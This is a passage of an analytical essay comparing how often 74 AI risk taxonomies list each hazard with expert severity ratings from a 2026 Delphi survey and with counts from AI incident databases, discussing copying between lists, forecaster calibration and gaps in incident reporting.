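Authors listed the hazards in Weidinger's paper less often than the others before it was published and more often afterwards, as we would expect if they were copying from it. But six documents are a small sample for this comparison, and two of them are about the dangers of very advanced AI. Language models also became the main kind of AI that people used during the same period. Authors who had never read the paper would still have listed toxic content and false information, because chatbots were producing both.

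Weidinger's list also shaped the repository's headings. Slattery and colleagues started from the 2022 version partly because it and its sister papers were among the most cited they had found, and partly because it was comprehensive. They based their classification of causes on a 2016 paper by Yampolskiy, partly for the same reason. A hazard on Weidinger's list therefore had a heading ready when the coding began. Other hazards got one only after the team noticed entries that didn't fit, which for multi-agent risks took until 2025 and affected the count as described above. A popular list can thus shape the figures in a second way, even if no other author copies it.

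Some of these documents also share authors. Uuk and Slattery, who co-wrote the repository, both worked on Uuk and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy, one of the two documents that list AI welfare. Kasirzadeh, who studied the divide between ethics and safety, co-wrote that taxonomy and Weidinger's 2021 and 2022 papers. There is nothing improper about this in a small field with few specialists, but it means that a hazard found in both the repository's headings and Uuk's list does not reflect two independent opinions.

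Copying could explain why AI welfare and multi-agent risks have stayed rare, since authors who start from a famous list won't find either there. It can't explain every listing of multi-agent risks, because Anwar and colleagues and Gipiškis and colleagues both included them in 2024, before Hammond and colleagues published the best-known treatment in 2025.

### What 74 overlapping lists are worth

Copying matters because agreement is persuasive only when people reach it separately. The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic theorem on this in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with one right answer, and each voter independently has the same probability *p* of being right. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

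Many mediocre judges can outperform one good one when they decide by majority vote. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time with five voters, 80% with 17, and 96% with 75. The 74 taxonomies might work the same way if each list were a vote on whether a hazard matters.

There are two problems with this. First, leaving a hazard out is often not a vote against it, as the testing documents show. By Slattery and colleagues' percentages, only five of the 24 subdomains appear in more than half of the documents, so a majority vote would dismiss the other 19, including fraud and job losses. Second, the theorem requires independent voters. If 74 authors all followed one list, their majority would be right only as often as that list.

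Most collections fall between full independence and complete copying. Suppose each of *n* lists gives an estimate with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two lists have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is then

σ² (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

An average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of lists:

***m*** = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

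With a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of lists among the 74 is 74 ÷ 4.65, or about 16. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 74 ÷ 15.6, or about 5. Collecting more lists doesn't help much, because the effective number, *m*, can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.2, doubling the number of lists to 148 would raise *m* only from 4.7 to 4.9.

This goes a long way towards explaining the absurd result from the previous section, where treating every list as independent testimony multiplied the odds that multi-agent risks are unimportant by more than two billion billion. A rough correction is to keep the same assumptions but shrink the 69 omissions and five listings in proportion to the effective number:

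| Correlation between lists' errors | Effective number of lists | Odds of "unimportant" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | over 2 billion billion |
| 0.05 | 16 | about 9,000 |
| 0.09 | 10 | about 270 |
| 0.2 | 5 | about 15 |

Even the last row gives the omissions too much weight as evidence, because it still assumes that every author considered the hazard and that the coders had a category for it.

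In the grid, two documents picked at random agree on an average of 59% of the subdomains, either both including a subdomain or both omitting it. Chance alone would produce 54% agreement, because the average subdomain appears in 35% of the coded documents. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, the lists score about 0.09. Some pairs agree more than this average, such as Weidinger's first two papers, which agree completely.

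A good objection to all of this is that authors may agree because the hazard is real. Doctors' lists of the dangers of smoking all include lung cancer, and nobody would discount them for being similar. The *r* in the formula is the correlation between the lists' errors, so agreement on a correct answer does not count towards it. If all the agreement in the grid came from authors recognising the same important hazards, *r* would be zero and the 74 lists would count in full. If it all came from borrowing and shared habits, *r* would be about 0.09 and they would count as about ten.

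The grid can't show how much of a hazard's count reflects shared insight and how much reflects shared error, because that requires a measure of importance that doesn't come from the lists. It can show whether safety and ethics researchers agree. The two groups seldom engage with each other's work, so a hazard that both list is less likely to owe its count to copying within one of them. Unfair discrimination is common on both sides, appearing in 57% of the documents with a safety outlook and 68% of the others. Competitive dynamics appears in 31% of the safety documents but only 8% of the others. The researchers who list it may have noticed a danger that others missed, or they may have learned to worry about it from one another.

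## Expert severity ratings compared with coverage

In a 2026 survey by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts rated the 24 subdomains used in the MIT repository. Their ratings provide a measure of importance that doesn't come from the taxonomies. Earlier surveys mostly covered how dangerous AI is overall, and few compared one AI hazard with another.

### How the survey worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Repeating the questions lets someone who misread a definition correct the mistake, and anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with a famous colleague. The first round was in September 2025, and two more followed in October and November. In the later rounds, the experts saw charts of earlier ratings, other people's comments and AI-generated summaries of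 those comments. The form already contained their previous answers, which they could keep or change. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

Panel members needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The team emailed people identified from conferences and publications, asked them to suggest colleagues, opened a public form where people could nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks. It could track responses only for the emails and the suggested colleagues. Of the 826 people invited in those two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey, so roughly 100 panel members came through the form or professional networks.

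Among panel members who named their employer, 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations. Twelve worked in government and nine at leading AI companies. The panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe, and two people were in Africa.

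Each expert rated only the hazards they said they knew about. The main question, as published by MIT FutureTech, asked how likely the hazard was to cause each level of harm between 2025 and 2030. Experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations keep doing what they do now and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Experts from every field also chose up to three of the 24 hazards as their greatest concerns.

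### The hazards with the highest ratings

These five hazards had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Hazard | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
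| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

A catastrophe here means harm at level 5 on the severity scale, which is more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable damage of another kind.

The order of the five hazards in the table means very little. The first and fifth differ by only 0.05 points in their means, whereas the mitigation scenario lowered every hazard's mean by at least 0.36. The intervals for catastrophe also overlap, with 17% and 18% falling inside all five.

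The two measures can also rank a hazard differently. False information ranks fifth by mean severity despite its fairly low chance of catastrophe, because raters expected it to do steady damage even without one. Without the points that experts gave to the catastrophic level, mean severity is 3.21 for false information and 3.08 for dangerous capabilities. The chance of catastrophe is the better figure to compare with coverage because an average of level numbers is a poor guide to expected harm, although the chance of catastrophe ignores lesser harms.

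Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mixed up the two measures when it presented the five hazards in the table as the ones most likely to cause a catastrophe. False information doesn't belong on that list, because AI systems that pursue their own goals and governance failure both rank above it. Saeri and colleagues put the first at 9% with mitigations, down eight points, which implies about 17% under business as usual. Governance failure is at 14%. Axios also described the results as a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, but a $100 billion loss with no deaths would count too.

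### Ratings and document shares

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* has interactive charts for all 24 hazards, and Saeri and colleagues have put their data online. But the text of their paper gives or implies the chance of catastrophe under business as usual for only seven. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports an eighth figure, 17% for environmental harm. This figure is less reliable than the others, since PPC Land wrongly names fraud as the panel's top concern. The table below compares these eight values with the number of documents that list each hazard in Slattery and colleagues' grid.

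| Hazard | Chance of catastrophe | Documents (of 74) | Rank by coverage (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 19 | 19th |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 43 | 2nd |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 29 | 8th |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 27 | Joint 9th |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 35 | 6th |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 14 | 20th |
| Governance failure | 14% | 20 | 18th |
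| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 27 | Joint 9th |

The rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.16 if we treat the three hazards near 17% as tied. Depending on their true order, it could be between 0 and 0.3. This is weak evidence that coverage and severity are unrelated. With only eight hazards, a correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Experts also rated most of the eight highly, and a relationship that is clear across all 24 hazards could be hard to see among the top few.

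The five hazards that the most taxonomies list are unfair discrimination, cyberattacks and weapons, loss of privacy, lack of capability or robustness, and disinformation and surveillance. Only one of these, cyberattacks and weapons, is also among the five hazards with the highest mean severity. Two lists of five drawn at random from 24 hazards would share about one on average, so the overlap is no larger than expected by chance.

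Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the least coverage relative to their severity. Experts put both at the top by mean severity, but they rank 19th and 20th by coverage. Unfair discrimination, privacy and robustness rank first, third and fourth by coverage, but none is among the five most severe hazards or the five whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% with mitigations. The paper's text doesn't give exact ratings for these three, so they could be just below the top five or far below it.

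The mismatch for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics probably comes in part from the repository's rule that each entry goes in only one subdomain. An entry about dangerous capabilities can be filed under weapons instead, and one about competitive dynamics under lack of robustness, which lowers the coverage counts for both hazards. The experts were free to count the same harm under more than one hazard. Someone who rated both dangerous capabilities and weapons could count the same pandemic in both ratings, and someone who rated competitive dynamics would naturally include the harm from products that developers released too soon.

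The ratings also vary much less than the document counts, which run from 2 to 45. Experts gave every hazard at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, so the highest business-as-usual figure, 21.5%, is at most about four times the lowest. The paper's text doesn't give a business-as-usual figure for multi-agent risks, but it must be at least 5%. If the ratings are roughly right, multi-agent risks are not trivial, despite their low document count.

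### Who rated each hazard

The number of raters per hazard ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. An average expert claimed to know about eight or nine of the 24. Since Saeri and colleagues published the number of raters for every subdomain, we can compare expertise with coverage across the whole list:

| Hazard | Experts who claimed knowledge (of 272) | Documents (of 74) |
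|---|---|---|
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 | 22 |
| Governance failure | 155 | 20 |
| Pollution of information ecosystem | 112 | 12 |
| Multi-agent risks | 109 | 5 |
| Unfair discrimination | 100 | 45 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 84 | 43 |
| AI welfare | 48 | 2 |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 27 |

Across all 24 subdomains, the rank correlation between document share and the number of experts who claimed knowledge of the subject is 0.00. More experts claimed knowledge of multi-agent risks than of unfair discrimination. AI welfare, which appears in two taxonomies, had more raters than environmental harm, which appears in 27. But the panel was not a random sample of the field. Its members were recruited partly through networks of people concerned with AI risk, and they judged their own expertise. A panel drawn from data centre engineering or climate policy would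 have produced very different figures for environmental harm.

Because different people rated different hazards, a high rating may partly reflect who gave it. People often choose to study a hazard because they think it is dangerous, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own fields. They also note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than those who don't. If every volunteer were equally pessimistic, the ranking would not change. But if the 68 people who rated competitive dynamics were more pessimistic by temperament than the 71 who rated false information, that could account for the whole difference between 16.6% and 12.8%.

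The question about top concerns partly avoids this problem, because the experts could choose from all 24 hazards. If all the hazards had been equally worrying and everyone had chosen three, each would have received 12.5%. The most common choices were:

- cyberattacks and weapons (26.8%)
- power centralization (23.5%)
- disinformation and surveillance (22.1%)
- pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality (21.6%)
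- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

Saeri and colleagues write that all 272 experts answered this question, but no whole number of people out of 272 rounds to 21.6%. The published percentages fit 213 respondents, close to the 214 who finished all three rounds. With 213 respondents, second and fifth place would differ by only four people.

Cyberattacks and weapons, power centralization, and dangerous capabilities are on this list and also among the five most severe hazards. Competitive dynamics and false information are among those five but not on this list. Loss of consensus reality is a new mismatch with coverage, since only 12 of the 74 taxonomies list it. Disinformation appears in 36 taxonomies and is one of the five most-listed hazards, two of which are now on this list.

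Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 8th among the expert panel's top concerns but 20th by severity, and it is joint 14th by coverage. Taxonomies could therefore seem to list it too little or too often, depending on which of the panel's rankings is used. Saeri and colleagues suggest two reasons why the rankings differ. Hazards outside a person's own field may be memorable without being severe, or the experts may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, is hard to measure in deaths, dollars or damaged infrastructure.

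The ratings are not fully independent of the taxonomies. Slattery helped lead both the repository and the survey, and the experts rated the repository's own headings, so they could not rate a hazard with no heading, such as harm to animals. Some people who wrote taxonomies also co-wrote the survey, including Gipiškis, whose taxonomy covers more subdomains than any other. Many of the survey's co-authors were on its expert panel. These links would tend to make the ratings agree with taxonomy coverage, so they can't explain why the agreement is so weak.

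### What counted as severe harm

MIT FutureTech told experts to rate a hazard that could cause several types of harm by the most severe one. A hazard therefore counted as catastrophic if it reached that level in just one of the scale's ten areas, and financial loss was probably the easiest area in which to reach it.

One panellist quoted by PPC Land pointed out that it takes little to reach the middle of the scale. If generative AI put 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each out of work for a year, they would lose $10 million, well over the $1 million at which "substantial" financial harm begins. The top of the scale is harder to reach, but an economic change could get there without any single disaster. At the same salary, 400,000 people out of work for the full five years would lose $100 billion in wages. That would be serious, but few people would think it as bad as a million deaths.

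A comment on false information shows how such totals could affect the ratings. The panellist estimated that scams cost Australia alone about $10 billion a year and that the worldwide figure was well above the threshold for a catastrophe, which is equivalent to $20 billion a year over five years. But scams belong under fraud, not false information, and the estimate appears to cover all scams, including the many that don't involve AI. One comment doesn't show how many other panellists made the same mistakes. Still, false information had just 71 raters, so a few ratings of this kind could help to explain its place in the top five.

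There is a wider problem of whether to count harm that would have happened anyway. A panellist who rated unequal performance across groups asked whether to rate the total harm or the difference that AI makes. The panellist gave the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and the panellist thought this could cause dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that many of these patients couldn't get because their insurance doesn't cover it. The formula would look much less harmful compared with no test than compared with a perfect one.

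Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Vasco Grilo raised the same question. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes of harm instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, Grilo suggested, perhaps AI hadn't increased the risks and people merely associated it with them because it was becoming part of everything.

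The survey's wording partly answers Grilo's objection, because raters were asked about harm "from" each hazard and the definitions describe AI as the source. But the severity levels describe total damage, and Saeri and colleagues did not also ask raters to estimate what would happen without AI. The objection is strongest for hazards that existed long before AI, such as fraud, propaganda and inequality, and weaker for AI systems that pursue their own goals, which can't exist without AI. If some raters counted all fraud or all inequality, not just the part due to AI, the survey would overstate the severity of older problems relative to new ones, making it harder to tell whether taxonomies give the new ones too little space.

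The severity scale left out harm to AI systems, which is a more basic problem for the AI welfare rating. When asked who was responsible for dealing with this hazard, the 48 raters also disagreed about whether it meant harm to the systems or to people. AI welfare's low score therefore can't confirm that the 72 taxonomies that omit it were right to do so.

### What the mitigation scenario can show

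A claim that a hazard is neglected also requires some evidence that more effort would help. The second scenario looks like a source of such evidence. Paired comparisons found that experts expected less harm with mitigations for all 24 hazards, and the differences were far too consistent to be chance. Published figures for both scenarios exist for seven hazards, with PPC Land supplying the business-as-usual figure for environmental harm and the mitigated one for false information:

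| Hazard | Business as usual | With mitigations | Fall, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 60% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | about 45% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 7% | about 45% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 45% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% | about 45% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | about 40% |
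| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | about 30% |

Inequality and unemployment also stayed above 10%, at 11%.

Saeri and colleagues caution that a large fall has several possible explanations. Experts may have thought the hazard was easier to reduce, or that work on it was already under way. The hazard may also have started higher and so had further to fall, since a hazard at 8% cannot drop by ten points. Measuring each fall as a share of the starting figure removes much of this last effect, and most hazards then show similar falls. The exceptions are competitive dynamics and environmental harm, which start at about the same level, so room to fall can't explain why one ends at 7% and the other at 12%.

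The scenario assumes that governments and organisations make the effort. For competitive dynamics, getting rivals to make that effort is the hardest part of the problem, and experts who accepted the assumption had set it aside. The ratings therefore don't show that races between developers are easier to deal with than pollution from data centres. The comparison is also weak because only 34 experts rated environmental harm, and its starting figure is the less secure one from PPC Land.

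The scenario also didn't specify how much effort anyone would make. Saeri and colleagues considered naming a figure, such as a percentage of GDP, but thought even specialists wouldn't know what it would mean in practice. They accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. Without knowing the amount of effort, we can't use a fall in expected harm to measure tractability. Saeri and colleagues also say they did not ask how tractable each hazard is.

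The survey is more useful for testing whether authors leave out hazards that nobody is responsible for fixing. Experts scored seven types of organisation and person on their responsibility for each hazard, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). General-purpose AI developers had a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every hazard, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored similarly for most. So the experts held someone responsible for almost every hazard, including those that few taxonomies mention. They disagreed more about companies that supply computing power and data. Saeri and colleagues give the example of multi-agent risks, where the answer depends on how much blame a distant supplier deserves.

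### Experts and forecasters

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because rating 24 technical hazards takes knowledge that generalists lack. But specialists may be worse calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster's 10% predictions come true about 10% of the time. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, usually about politics and economics over a year or two, tend to give much lower probabilities of extreme outcomes than specialists do.

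Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed widely about AI risk in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01%, and the AI experts' was 0.35%. For human extinction from AI by 2100, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. Months of discussion between the groups did little to close the gap. Nobody can yet say who was right about 2100, and the superforecasters' good record on short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events.

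The survey's figures, at up to 21.5% by 2030, are far higher than either group's. Much of the difference must come from the definitions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while the survey also counted a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", citing a Metaculus question. This is a loose test, since 2% is within an order of magnitude of 20%. The Metaculus question also used different thresholds, of 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss.

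The question's format may also have raised the figures. An expert with no idea what to expect might divide the 100 points evenly among the five severity levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest figures in the survey. The panel didn't answer entirely this way, because equal shares would give a mean severity of 3.0 and the top hazards are near 3.5. But people who are unsure often spread their answers over the available options, and when one of the five levels is catastrophic, a large chance of catastrophe looks like a moderate answer.

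Calibration matters most for claims about the absolute level of risk. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, Neil Thompson says that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. Saeri and colleagues make a similar comparison with the safety guidelines for American dams. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 hazards reach 10%, but if the experts overestimated every probability tenfold, none would be above about 2%. That might still be intolerable for a dam.

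Comparing the ratings with coverage is less sensitive to exaggeration because it uses only the order of the hazards. Dividing every probability by ten would leave that order unchanged, but it could change if experts exaggerated some hazards more than others. For example, if they overestimated dangerous capabilities tenfold and false information twofold, the corrected figures would be about 2% and 6%, and false information would rank higher.

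Uneven errors of this kind are plausible. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for hazards with no track record, including dangerous capabilities, power centralization and AI systems that pursue their own goals. For cybercrime, experts can start from years of loss estimates. The study had no comparison group of superforecasters, so it is unknown whether superforecasters would have ranked the 24 hazards in the same order.

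## Incident records compared with coverage

The ratings that Saeri and colleagues collected are forecasts. Incident databases provide a different check on taxonomies because they count harms that people have already reported. If coverage tracked importance, the hazards that most taxonomies list should appear often in these reports, with two large exceptions, rare disasters and unreported harms.

### How the databases work

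The AI Incident Database is a public archive of news about AI failures and harms. Anyone can submit a report, and volunteer editors check submissions and group those about the same event. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the database includes alleged harms and near-harms involving AI systems as incidents, and calls harms that someone merely anticipates "issues".

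According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by the repository's subdomains. Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the model first summarises the reports on an incident, identifies the harms and picks a subdomain. It then rates how severe the harms were without seeing the original articles, because journalists' commentary had skewed earlier ratings.

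The tracker scores ten kinds of harm, such as physical harm and financial loss, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Saeri and colleagues adapted their severity scale partly from this one. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. In the expert survey, the limit for financial loss rises at least 100-fold with each level. If the tracker's levels are as far apart, a two-point error could misstate a loss by a factor of 10,000 or more. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since reported that the tool agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but still advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

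The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a third system, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to group news articles about the same event. It grew by about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as one in which it could plausibly lead to harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that official definitions disagree about whether to count harm that never happened.

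These differences affect the totals. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third collection, AIAAIC. Dropping events without actual harm and merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. About two-thirds of them (6,129) were in the OECD monitor but in neither of the hand-curated databases. Anyone who relies on one database therefore misses many of the harms that newspapers reported.

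### Incident shares and document shares

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) gives the tracker's totals by domain on 10 June 2026, when it held 1,498 incidents. The tracker puts each incident in a single domain, so its shares add up to 100%, but a taxonomy lists about eight subdomains, so document shares add up to far more. To make the two comparable, the last column below gives each domain's share of all 607 crosses in the repository's grid.

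| Domain | Incidents (of 1,498) | Share of incidents | Share of taxonomy crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 567 | 38% | 17% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% | 20% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% | 13% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% | 6% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% | 11% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 | 2% | 24% |

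Socioeconomic and environmental harm has the most crosses and the fewest incidents. It leads in crosses partly because it has six subdomains, so one document can add six crosses to it but only two to misinformation. The number of subdomains can't explain most of the gap between crosses and incidents, though. The average socioeconomic subdomain appears in 24 taxonomies, close to the overall average of 25, but has only four incidents, compared with an overall average of 62.

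Subdomain figures are older and less complete. The AI Incident Database publishes counts for only the five largest subdomains, based on 988 incidents, roughly the number it held in early 2025. Subtracting these counts from the domain totals gives limits on the number of incidents in some of the other subdomains. For example, misuse has 283 incidents, of which 193 are fraud and manipulation and 84 are disinformation and surveillance, leaving six for cyberattacks and weapons.

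Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, used language models to extract a much larger set of 54,386 incidents from Chinese and English news and to label them with the repository's subdomains. They list only the six most frequent subdomains, and the sixth has a share of 5.9%.

| Subdomain | Document share | AI Incident Database | RiskNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 53% | 26% | 20% |
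| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 36% | 20% | 12% |
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 12% | under 6% |
| False or misleading information | 36% | 11% | 11% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 49% | 9% | under 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 58% | under 1% | 18% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 47% | under 1% | under 6% |
| Pollution of information ecosystem | 16% | under 1% | under 6% |

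Fraud is the clearest case of a hazard that is common in incidents but not in taxonomies. It ranks joint ninth by document share but second in the AI Incident Database. In a later snapshot from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, it had grown to 329 of roughly 1,200 incidents, or 27%. Besides scams, the subdomain includes cases such as a student's plagiarised essay and a sexual deepfake of a classmate. Around half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, video or voices, and many taxonomies predate the wide use of such systems.

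False information is also more prominent in incidents than in taxonomies. The opposite is true of AI systems that pursue their own goals, which nearly half of the taxonomies list, and of almost everything in the socioeconomic domain: power centralization, inequality, competitive dynamics, governance failure and environmental harm.

Cyberattacks and weapons, the second most-listed hazard in the repository, could go in either group, depending on the source. They make up 0.6% of the AI Incident Database's classified incidents but 18% of RiskNet's. About two-thirds of the reports behind RiskNet's incidents come from a commercial archive of Chinese news, which may cover different events. An incident in RiskNet can also have several labels, so a hacked chatbot could count under both cyberattacks and security flaws. RiskNet's labels are also unreliable. On test incidents, the model that Zhang and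 colleagues used averaged 0.37 across subdomains, on a scale where 1 means no missed or mistaken labels.

Coverage nonetheless seems to agree better with incidents than with expert ratings. The five most-listed hazards include three of the five most frequent in the AI Incident Database (disinformation and surveillance, unfair discrimination, and lack of robustness), but only one of the five that experts rated most severe. An overlap of three or more would occur by chance about 5% of the time. With RiskNet, though, the overlap falls to two, and an overlap of two or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

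If the agreement is real, the most likely reason is that taxonomy authors read the news. Some do so systematically, like Stanley and Lettie at MITRE, who worked from 135 incidents. Their taxonomies would then partly track how often a harm makes headlines rather than how much damage it does. The AI Incident Database gives one entry each to a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers, and to an image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll.

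### Studies that compare lists with incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison so far, between the 967 risks then in the MIT repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The team had GPT-4o sort each incident into the repository's domains three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice.

| Domain | Share of listed risks | Share of incidents |
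|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 18% | 4% |

These figures are shares of items, so long lists count for more, but the pattern matches the June 2026 data. Rao and colleagues also looked at model cards, the descriptions that developers post with their models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Malicious use made up only 4% of the risks on those cards. Developers mostly wrote about bias and technical faults, which they can test for themselves.

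Rao and colleagues call the scarcity of misuse and misinformation risks in the lists a blind spot among experts. Where a risk is more common in the lists than in the incidents, as socioeconomic harm is, they call the researchers' attention "forward-looking", because such harms take longer to appear and rarely make the news. Both readings are plausible, but the comparison is also consistent with the opposite ones. Someone who trusted incident counts completely could say that researchers worry too much about inequality, while someone who distrusted the counts could say that deepfake scams get into the database because they make good stories.

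The blind spot may also be smaller than it appears, because people classified the listed risks while a language model classified the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested the model on the listed risks, it disagreed with the human coders about 17% of the time, most often by putting a risk under malicious use (32 cases) or misinformation (26 cases) when the coders had put it elsewhere. If the model made the same errors with incidents, they could account for up to three of the five percentage points in the gap for malicious use and up to three of the seven for misinformation.

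Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the risks that companies list in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies that sell shares in the United States must use these filings to describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would care about. For 1,901 incidents, the team could examine filings that a company involved had made before and after the event. In half the cases, the company had never listed the type of risk that caused the harm. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of what the team calls social system harms, a group made up of power centralization, disinformation and surveillance, and pollution of the information ecosystem.

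Companies also rarely added a risk because of their own experience. The team found 972 occasions when a company began to list a type of risk, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type involving the company. Of the same 972, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. One company listed cyberattacks and weapons at the end of 2022, and 45% of companies did by the third quarter of 2026. Company lawyers write for different readers than taxonomy writers do, and they have no reason to list a harm that costs shareholders nothing. But the timing is still good evidence that a hazard can spread through a set of lists because it has become widely discussed.

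In *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) describe a website that makes such comparisons easier by putting the repository's risks, the tracker's incidents and governance documents for each subdomain on one page. They suggest that researchers use it to find hazards with extensive academic coverage but few incidents, or the reverse. They also warn that the tracker assigns each incident to only one domain, although many incidents span several.

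### What the records miss

The AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAC all consist of incidents reported in publicly available news, according to *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI failures. Companies rarely report incidents themselves. In Allmendinger and colleagues' sample, the company involved reported the incident in its own filings in 33 of 1,901 cases. Thompson says in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for NIST, that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported.

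In RiskNet, the average incident has about five reports and the most famous has 151, but 30% of incidents have just one. Since so many were one article away from being missed, many others probably had no article at all. Some of the single reports may instead belong with others about the same event, because the software that grouped the reports tended to split incidents too finely in tests.

Language also affects which incidents get recorded. Allmendinger and colleagues say that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A voice-cloning scam in Lagos or Jakarta may get a paragraph in a local paper and never reach an editor who would submit it to a database. RiskNet reduces this problem for one language by including Chinese news, but the reasons its ranking differs from the others are then hard to separate.

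Slow and diffuse harms are hard to record for a more basic reason, because an incident needs a date, a system and a victim. An older version of MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* showed no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. Some socioeconomic and environmental harms are recorded when they are sudden and somebody measures them. Allmendinger and colleagues describe how changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The same loss spread over ten years would probably not have produced an incident to record.

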